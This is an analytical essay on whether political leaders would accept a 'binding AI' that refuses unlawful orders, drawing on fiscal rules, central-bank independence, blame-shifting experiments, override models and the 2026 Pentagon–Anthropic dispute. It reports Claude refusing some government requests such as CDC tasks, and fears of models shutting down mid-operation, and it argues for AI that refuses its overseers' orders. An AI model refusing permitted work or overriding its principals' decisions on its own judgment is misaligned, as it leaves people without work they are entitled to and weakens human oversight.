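Congress tried something stronger in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The board was to have 15 expert members. If Medicare spending per person was projected to grow faster than a target, the board would propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed others of the same size or rejected them by a large majority. If the board did not act, the law gave the job to the health secretary, so that leaving seats empty would not disable the rule.

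This was close to an ideal blame shield. The board would have chosen unpopular cuts, and members of Congress could have said that the law left them almost no way to stop the board. But opponents called it a "death panel", even though the law forbade it to ration care. No president nominated a member. Health spending grew slowly enough that the requirement to make savings never took effect, and Congress repealed the board in February 2018 as part of a budget deal.

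Congress abolished this constraint before it had blocked anything. Many of those who voted for repeal had opposed the board from the beginning, so they were not turning against something that had shielded them. But others supported repeal too. In November 2017 the House passed a separate repeal bill by 307 to 111, with many Democrats in favour.

The board had enemies from the day the law passed, but the people it might have helped had not yet received anything. A new binding AI would similarly give leaders little protection from blame until it had made some unpopular decisions, and opponents could describe its future decisions however they liked. A leader who inherited such an AI before it had started work could remove it and lose almost nothing.

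### Sweden's pension brake

The automatic balancing mechanism in Sweden's public pension system has survived since 2001. It compares the system's assets with its liabilities. If the assets are too small, pensions rise more slowly than wages, or fall, until the system balances again.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the mechanism was set to cut pensions by roughly 4.5% in 2010, an election year. In 2009 parliament spread the losses over a longer period by valuing the pension reserve funds at a three-year average instead of the latest figure. Pensions still fell by 3.0% in 2010 and by 4.3% in 2011. The government also cut pensioners' taxes, which offset some of the loss.

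Weaver is therefore right that Swedish politicians softened the cuts, but they did not cancel them. One likely reason is that five parties, from the centre-left to the right, had agreed on the pension system and promised to change it only together. A party that broke the agreement could have lost its say over later changes, and none of the five could easily gain votes by attacking a rule it had helped write. K was high for each of them. Softening the cuts also lowered V by removing much of the immediate pain.

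Compared with the American cases, the Swedish case suggests that a rule lasts longer if rival parties own it together and can adjust it slightly without breaking it. The Swedish parties left the formula alone and changed one of the numbers that went into it. This is worrying for binding AI, because a leader who did not want to be seen attacking an AI could do the same, for example by redefining what counts as an emergency or as a pensioner's income. The AI would still follow its rule, but it would produce the result the leader wanted.

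### Britain in the Exchange Rate Mechanism

The British government, by contrast, defended its rule until the rule collapsed. In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism and promised to keep the pound within 6% of a central rate of 2.95 German marks. To keep that promise, it had to hold interest rates high during a recession. Steven Kettell's *Does Depoliticisation Work?* (2008) uses this case to test whether a government can reduce its political responsibility for painful policies by tying itself to an outside rule.

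John Major had taken Britain in as finance minister and became prime minister the following month. His Conservative Party won the April 1992 election despite the recession, although the rule was only one of many influences on the result. By that summer, the rule was preventing interest rate cuts that the economy needed. V was large, but Major had staked his own reputation on membership, so leaving would have meant admitting failure. He was still publicly rejecting devaluation in September.

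Traders then decided that Britain could not hold up the pound's value. On 16 September 1992 the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, while the Bank of England spent billions buying pounds. The government gave up that evening. Ministers blamed Germany's central bank, but voters mostly blamed the government. The Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence and lost the 1997 election by a landslide. Interest rates had fallen to 6% by January 1993 and the economy recovered, but the government got little credit.

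K can therefore be highest for the leader who accepted the constraint, because removing it shows that accepting it was a mistake. A successor doesn't have this problem. This fits Argentina and the Federal Reserve, where the leaders who attacked the arrangement had inherited it. It also means that leaders turn against their *own* shields less than the general record of attacks suggests. A binding AI would probably be in more danger after a change of government than in the years just after its adoption.

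The Exchange Rate Mechanism is otherwise a distant analogy. It was an international agreement that currency traders could break by betting enough money against it, and a binding AI would not collapse that way.

### Why most constraints survive

In an average quarter, about 94% of the central banks in Binder's data faced no reported pressure. From 2010 to 2012, only about 1.5% a year lost some legal independence. Attacks don't seem to have become the norm since then. In a 2025 survey, about 15% of central banks reported pressure to change monetary policy or other worries about their independence, according to Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy*.

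But survival in an ordinary quarter is weak evidence that a constraint would survive a crisis. Most of the time the central bank isn't blocking anything a leader badly wants, so V is small and almost any constraint would survive. A fairer test would count only the quarters in which the bank blocked something vital to a leader, and none of these studies does that.

Market reactions discourage removal in some countries. Demiralp found that when Erdoğan called for lower interest rates, the lira lost an average of about 0.2% against the dollar that day and long-term interest rates rose. Investors expected the Turkish central bank to give in. They largely ignored similar demands from Trump because they didn't expect the Federal Reserve to do so. Markets therefore react most strongly to attacks on institutions that are already weak, and a leader can criticise a strong one with little market reaction.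 Rajan noted in 2019 that investors had become surprisingly relaxed about attacks on central banks, and he thought many of them wanted lower rates too.

Fear of investors' reactions would protect a binding AI only for decisions that investors care about. Lenders might panic if a finance minister switched off an AI that made a country's debt payments, but they would have less reason to react if an interior minister switched off one that refused unlawful arrests.

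Courts protected Cook, but the same ruling might give a binding AI less protection. The majority justified the Federal Reserve's independence by comparing it with the national banks that Congress created in the country's early decades. The same day, the Court held that the president must in general be able to fire the heads of executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service expects judges to look for similar historical precedents when they consider other officials. An agency that ran a binding AI would have no eighteenth-century precedent. If the president could fire the agency's head, the president could appoint someone willing to change the system.

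Cook could also defend herself. She hired lawyers, obtained an injunction and kept voting on interest rates. An AI can't sue to keep its job, so someone else would need a reason and a legal right to sue. That might be a citizen whose rights the AI protects, or the company that built it (the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is discussed in "What happened when an AI's limits blocked a government's aims?"). Replacing an AI could also attract less attention than firing a governor, because a government could describe a new version as routine maintenance. Scheurer and colleagues think leaders avoid dismissals partly because they are so visible.

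Leaders also have a reason to keep a body they can blame. A leader who takes control of interest rates can no longer blame the central bank for them, so S disappears along with the constraint. This incentive protects a body best when it makes many unpopular decisions and rarely blocks anything vital, as an AI that calculated pensions might. It gives much less protection to an AI that does nothing noticeable for years and then refuses an order to use the army. The leader could rarely have blamed such an AI for anything, and so would lose very little by removing it.

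## What happened when an AI's limits blocked a government's aims?

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, because Anthropic would not lift two limits on the model's military use. This is the closest real case to a leader confronting a binding AI, but a company set the limits, they went beyond what the law required, and they rested mostly on a contract.

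### The terms the military first accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic allowed the military more uses than it allowed ordinary customers, including some offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding to strike.

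President Trump's government bought more of Anthropic's services with these limits in place. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon apparently accepted the limits because it wanted the product, a motive unrelated to blame. That motive disappears once a similar product is available without the limits.

The two limits in the Pentagon's contract were also weaker than those of a binding AI, because they depended mainly on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the contract. It also could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude could still refuse some requests because of how Anthropic had trained it. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control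 and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

### Three months of negotiation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contracts with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, from December until early March. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

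Michael later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to request one. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The exception would have worked rather like an override, but under the company's control.

Distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used Claude.

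Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

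Amodei refused on 26 February. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later admitted that this order had no basis in statute. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) explains that he did so under two different laws. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

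### What each side argued

The government's main argument was about who should decide how the military fights. Trump wrote that those decisions belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that a company may refuse to work for the military but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike the president, Anthropic's leaders don't answer to voters.

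The government also argued that a constrained model could fail during an operation. A soldier relying on Claude to analyse a threat might not have time to find another tool if Claude refused. The government added that Anthropic might train its values into the next version in ways the Pentagon's tests would miss.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. The company opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could find out about Americans. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

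That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto, since the Pentagon could have kept all its freedom of action by dropping Claude. But dropping a model gets harder as more military systems depend on it, so the government had some reason to object to the limits before it relied on Claude more heavily.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. If so, the limits did not block anything it wanted to do at the time. It may have wanted to keep those uses available for later, or feared that accepting two limits would encourage suppliers to demand more. Leaders may therefore oppose a binding AI well before it refuses an important order.

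### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
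| Anthropic's power to interfere | None over a delivered model, and the Pentagon tests each new one | It shapes each new version through training |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin relied heavily on how the government had behaved. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The government first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim when the company showed it could not. Michael's friendly email the day after the designation also made it hard to believe he thought the company was a saboteur. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott too.

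The appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions did not matter. The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh the danger of such shutdowns against the risks of an AI with fewer limits.

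Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the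 executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

If Lin is right about the motive, the case may show more about how this government treats critics than about how leaders treat limits on AI. But the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in autumn 2025, before the quarrel became public, and in January Hegseth demanded the same term from every AI supplier. The government probably wanted the limits gone whatever Anthropic said about them. The public quarrel better explains why the government punished the company instead of just changing suppliers.

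### The terms other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". His January order applied to all of them, so companies that have signed new contracts since then have presumably agreed to allow any lawful use.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He wasn't neutral, since he had just lost the business to OpenAI. But if OpenAI's contract follows Hegseth's order, the layer probably can't stop a lawful use that the Pentagon insists on.

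Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court. Their employers have less reason to follow Anthropic's example after seeing what it cost. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

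### Limits without a blame shield

The dispute also hurt the government. It gave up a model that Hegseth had praised, just as a war was starting, and some contractors had to rebuild products that used Claude. The government then spent months in court and lost one of the two cases. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude, which would have been less disruptive.

Still, removing Claude was easier than it looks. Other companies could supply similar models, and the Pentagon had months to replace Claude. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. K, the cost of removal in the condition for staying bound, was therefore fairly low.

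Nothing in Lin's account of the negotiations suggests that anyone in the government valued the limits as protection from blame. Trump and Hegseth publicly insisted that they should decide. Trump wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country", which a leader trying to shift responsibility would be unlikely to say. He did blame Anthropic for putting troops in danger, but he used that accusation to justify removing the limits.

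The case is a weak test of blame avoidance, though, because Trump did not need an excuse for withholding mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Few voters were demanding either. A limit on something his supporters wanted, such as mass arrests without warrants, would have tested the motive better. The government also had not adopted the limits to shift blame, so the case shows only that it fought limits that did not protect it from blame.

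Trump's government later took credit for a similar-sounding limit, the November agreement with China on human involvement in military operations. But that agreement lets each government decide what counts as involvement, whereas Anthropic's contract gave a company control over a limit. The government may have cared more about who controlled the limit than about what it prohibited.

### Would limits set by law be easier to bear?

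Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" would not apply to a limit passed by Congress, so the government would lose its best argument. His own contract term, "any lawful use", might even help to enforce the limit. If a statute banned the use of AI for mass surveillance, the contract would not permit it either. A law would also apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon would not have to fear that one company's values would shape the next model.

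An AI that only followed existing law might also allow more than Anthropic did. Some of what the company called mass surveillance may be legal, and Anthropic's complaint was partly that the law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon could accept such an AI more easily than Claude's terms, at least in theory.

But under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, and courts may never hear about a secret programme. A binding AI would take some of that power away. If it followed a court's interpretation of a surveillance statute and refused an order, the Pentagon could not overcome the refusal by finding a lawyer who disagreed. The dispute did not test whether the government would accept this limit, which may be the part of binding AI that leaders would find hardest to tolerate.

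The fear that a model would stop mid-operation would remain no matter who wrote the rule. It might even grow, because a binding AI would itself refuse to act, whereas Anthropic's two limits were mainly promises in a contract. A commander might prefer a predictable statute to a company's policy, but would still worry that the AI could mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one.

Limits set by law might also have weaker defenders in court. Anthropic could sue because it was a private company with rights to free speech and due process, which a federal agency running a binding AI would not have against the president. Yet even Anthropic's victory protected the company more than it protected its limits, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The Pentagon can therefore escape the limits by no longer using Claude.

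If a law imposed the limits on every supplier, the government could not avoid them by switching suppliers. The president would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or the courts to narrow it, and either would be slow and public. The government could still secretly run a model without the limits, so someone outside the Pentagon would need the power to check which model it was using. But this government objected even to asking a supplier for an exception.

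## Would a right to override keep leaders willing to be bound?

A leader with an override would not have to ask for an exception, as the Pentagon would have had to ask Anthropic. But using the override would have consequences for the leader, such as having to announce it publicly and face the reaction. Leaders who know they can override the AI in an emergency might be more willing to accept it.

But an override also weakens leaders' excuse, because voters can blame a leader who could have overruled the AI and didn't. A leader without an override is better protected from blame, but has to fear that the AI will block an action at a critical moment.

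Australia has had a similar argument about its central bank. The law let the treasurer overrule the bank on interest rates, though no government had ever done so, according to InDaily's *Labor rejects demand to force RBA interest rate cut* (2024). In September 2024 a senator from the Greens, a smaller party, complained that Treasurer Jim Chalmers had "done nothing about it despite having the power to reduce interest rates", as SBS reported. Chalmers had earlier planned to give up the power, which the party called an attempt to "wash his hands of responsibility" in *Greens will move amendment to retain s11 of RBA Act* (2024). He later offered to keep the power with new limits, according to Super Review's *Chalmers considers overriding RBA to secure Greens support*. Both criticisms came from political opponents and don't show how many voters agreed.

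### Does keeping control bring the blame back?

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested how much blame people avoid by handing over a decision completely. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could share 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. One of the two players who stood to lose could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the others.

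First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when it was impossible, so many delegators were probably trying to avoid punishment. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers did not become harsher towards delegators as they gained experience.

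In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Delegating to the die cut the average punishment by 36%, from 4.64 points to 2.98, while delegating to a person cut it by 69%. Both reductions are larger than the one a leader needed in the first section's example of benefit cuts, which was a little over a fifth of the blame. But the participants were anonymous students playing for small sums, and survey respondents in the drunk-driving experiment did not blame the judge any less for following an algorithm.

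The first players could not take the decision back, so the experiment shows how much protection from blame delegation gives without an override, and offers only a hint about what an override would do. First players who delegated lost more when the second player was unfair (1.31) than second players lost when the first was unfair (0.75). Bartling and Fischbacher point out that the first player had passed up a chance to guarantee a fair split, which the second player never had. A leader with an override would likewise have a chance to step in every time the AI made an unpopular decision.

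They also propose a measure of responsibility that helps show how much this might matter. It divides responsibility in proportion to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI will order a pension cut, and voters think the leader would override half of such orders. The chance of a cut is 20% at first, 50% once the AI orders it, and 100% once the leader lets it stand. The leader caused 50 of the 80 points of increase, or about 63%. If voters expected the leader to override only one order in 20, the leader's share would be about 8%. By this measure, an override so burdensome that nobody expects the leader to use it takes away little of the leader's protection from blame. However, the measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so if voters thought of the AI as a kind of die, the leader would get all the responsibility.

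Some experiments suggest that people can keep control and still avoid blame. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, found that players who acted selfishly through an intermediary received less punishment, even though the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Similarly, Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, found that participants who read stories about a legislature blamed it less when it acted through an agency that could not change the outcome. If voters treated an AI like such an agency, a leader could avoid blame without being bound by the AI's decisions.

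A leader with an override also resembles a committee member with a veto. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson had groups of five divide money by weighted vote, and let the people who received the remainder punish individual members. The recipients mainly punished the member who had proposed an unfair division and the one with the most votes. The study found only weak evidence that they singled out members with a veto. So voters might blame the AI that "proposed" a pension cut more than the leader who allowed it. But the recipients didn't know how each member had voted, whereas voters would know that the leader had not overridden the AI.

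The effect of a right to override may depend on whether the leader has a realistic alternative. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone while an AI limited which of six actions they could choose. After a crash, people left with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option could still reject it, but doing nothing was unlikely to save the drone, and this formal right did not make them feel as responsible as the others. The study measured how responsible people felt, not how much others blamed them.

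### Voters may want an override too

Voters may dislike an AI that nobody can overrule, even though it would protect leaders best from blame. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the UK to read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. A third set described the same benefits but included a warning that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

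When people were told of AI's benefits, its use raised their trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised their sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When they were given any of the warnings, that sense rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. The share who felt they were losing control was 45% for human officials and 82% for an AI the government had come to depend on.

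An override might reassure people that the government could still do without the AI. But Wuttke and colleagues did not test an override, and they asked about the public's control, which a leader's power to overrule the AI might not restore. A right to appeal to a court might suit both voters and leaders better. It would let citizens challenge the AI's decisions without letting the leader interfere, so the leader could still blame the AI.

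### Lohmann's model of a costly override

In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, a government can overrule its central bank but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. The government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, because people then expect lower inflation. But such a banker would do too little to protect jobs in a severe recession, so the government keeps the right to overrule the banker.

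Suppose the banker always wants an interest rate of 5%, and the government's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rate and the one it wants. Overriding costs the government 9. In an ordinary year it wants 3%, so the gap is 2 and the loss is 4. Overriding would cost more than that, and the banker can safely keep the rate at 5%. In a crisis the government wants 0%, and a rate of 5% would cost it 25. The banker knows that it would override, and cuts the rate to 3%. The government's loss is then 9, the same as the cost of overriding, so it has no reason to act. (These figures are invented.)

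The government in this model never uses the override, because the banker always gives way just enough to prevent it, as Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* The bank therefore responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones, as Debelle and Fischer note in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* Australia's treasurers may have left their power unused because the central bank gave way like this, because they thought using it would do too much harm, or because they agreed with the bank.

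Lohmann points out that this kind of accommodation requires a person rather than a rule. Engineers could build an AI that predicts when a leader is about to override it and gives way first, but it would then carry out the orders the leader cared about most, which are the ones it most needs to be able to refuse. Many orders, such as one to postpone an election, also allow no middle position. A binding AI would therefore probably keep to its rule and leave the leader to decide whether overriding it is worth the consequences.

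Suppose a leader loses 10 by overriding the AI. The leader obeys when the AI blocks a favour for a local ally (worth 1) or a bonus for pensioners (worth 5), but overrides it when it blocks an order that could keep the leader in office (worth 50). The table shows what happens when the loss from overriding is larger or smaller.

| Cost of override | Blocked action worth 1 | Worth 5 | Worth 50 | Blame shield | Most the leader can lose |
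|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Obeys | Overrides | Overrides | Weak, because stopping the AI is cheap | 2 |
| 10 | Obeys | Obeys | Overrides | Good for everyday decisions, poor in a crisis | 10 |
| 100 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Strong | 50 |

A leader would readily accept the AI if the penalty for overriding it were 2, since the AI would hardly limit them, but they would get little protection from blame. At 100, the leader would have an excellent excuse but also good reason to refuse the whole system. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) finds the same reluctance in economic policy, and argues that the penalty for breaking a promise is a key reason governments avoid strong commitments on exchange rates.

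The binding therefore fails when the leader has the most at stake, unless overriding would lose the leader more than they could ever gain. These cases may not be the gravest for the country. A leader facing prison after an election may value postponing the vote at far more than 50, while one who cares little about a distant flood may not give up even 2 to send help that the rules forbid.

An override also does little to change the first section's results. A leader who can override the AI never loses more than overriding would take away, so the smaller of V and that loss replaces V in the inequality's term r·V. In the war example, the leader would accept the AI only if it removed at least 95% of the blame. If overriding means a loss of 2, the required share falls to 46%, still above the 20% the AI was assumed to remove. For benefit cuts, the same override lowers the required share from 22%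 to 15%, but the leader already accepted the AI without it.

### Who makes an override costly?

In Lohmann's later work, a government that breaks a commitment risks punishment from an audience that notices. Voters can remove a government, but they follow few of the details and may punish a justified exception as severely as an unjustified one. Experts can tell the two apart but are too few to decide an election. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money supply targets but kept its reputation because it explained each miss to specialists who understood the reasons.

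Ideally, an override would have minor consequences for a leader responding to an earthquake and ruinous ones for a leader trying to stay in power illegally. A law could approximate this by requiring a court to confirm within days that an emergency exists, and by penalizing the leader heavily if the court doesn't. The consequences would also depend on publicity, since others may never learn of an override used in secret.

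### Four designs that might make binding easier to accept

Instead of adjusting the consequences of an override, a government could change what the AI covers, who must approve an override, when the binding starts or whom else it binds. One can test whether blame avoidance would still be the leader's motive by asking whether the leader would accept the AI even if it removed no blame.

| Design | Blame | Credit | Fear of being blocked | Main motive |
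|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only routine or unpopular decisions | Falls on those decisions | Leader loses little | Low | Blame avoidance |
| Override by vote | Falls most if the leader asks and loses | Leader can claim a popular override | Depends on who controls the legislature | Blame avoidance |
| Start after the next election | No change until then | Leader gets credit for adopting it now | Lower | Credit, or insurance |
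| Bind rivals too | Falls slightly | Rivals lose credit too | High, but rivals share it | Protection from rivals |

The blame argument works best when the AI makes only routine or unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others and keep the means of winning favour for themselves. The leader in the benefit-cuts example would refuse an AI that removed no blame, so the motive is to avoid blame. But under this design the leader still controls the army, the police and elections. Control over even a routine decision can become valuable just before an election, when leaders may override the AI as Congress overrode Medicare's payment formula.

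A compulsory vote gives leaders a good excuse if they ask for an override and lose. If they never ask, voters can still blame them for not trying. The experiment by Duch and colleagues suggests that leaders who win will get most of the blame for what follows, because they proposed the override. They may also get the credit if it goes well.

How much a leader fears being blocked under this design depends on the legislature. Winning the vote might be easy for a leader with a loyal majority and very hard for one facing a hostile majority, so the AI would bind least where the legislature is already a weak check. Requiring the consent of a second body that the leader's party doesn't control would help. In Germany, changes to the central bank's law needed the consent of a chamber controlled by the regional governments. Lohmann describes how the central government got roughly the changes it wanted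 in 1957 and 1992, but only after delays and political damage. A vote is also too slow for some emergencies and too public for a secret operation. The vote reduces the leader's fear of being blocked but offers no other benefit, so a leader who accepts this design still does so mainly to avoid blame.

Delaying the start until after the next election reduces the leader's fear, but also the value of the protection from blame. If the leader in the war example has a 50% chance of re-election, the expected gain falls from 4 to 2 and the expected loss from 19 to 9.5. The leader would still refuse on those figures alone. But suppose that adopting the AI earns the leader 10 units of credit now. That is less than the original shortfall of 15 but more than the new one of 7.5. It also exceeds the expected loss of 9.5, so the credit would persuade this leader even if the AI removed no blame. A leader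 who expects to lose the election may instead want the AI as insurance, though the successor could repeal the law.

If the AI also binds rivals, it gives the leader some protection from them. An AI that refuses unlawful orders from the national government could also refuse them from regional governments run by the opposition, and from whoever wins the next election. Opponents could not attack the leader as weak for failing to order mass arrests without warrants, because the AI would refuse the same order from them. The leader would still fear being blocked in a crisis. But if the protection from rivals were worth 20 in the war example, the leader would accept the AI even if it removed no blame, because being bound would otherwise leave the leader only 19 worse off. The protection depends on the rivals' systems being as hard to override as the leader's own, so each side would need a way to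 inspect the other's.
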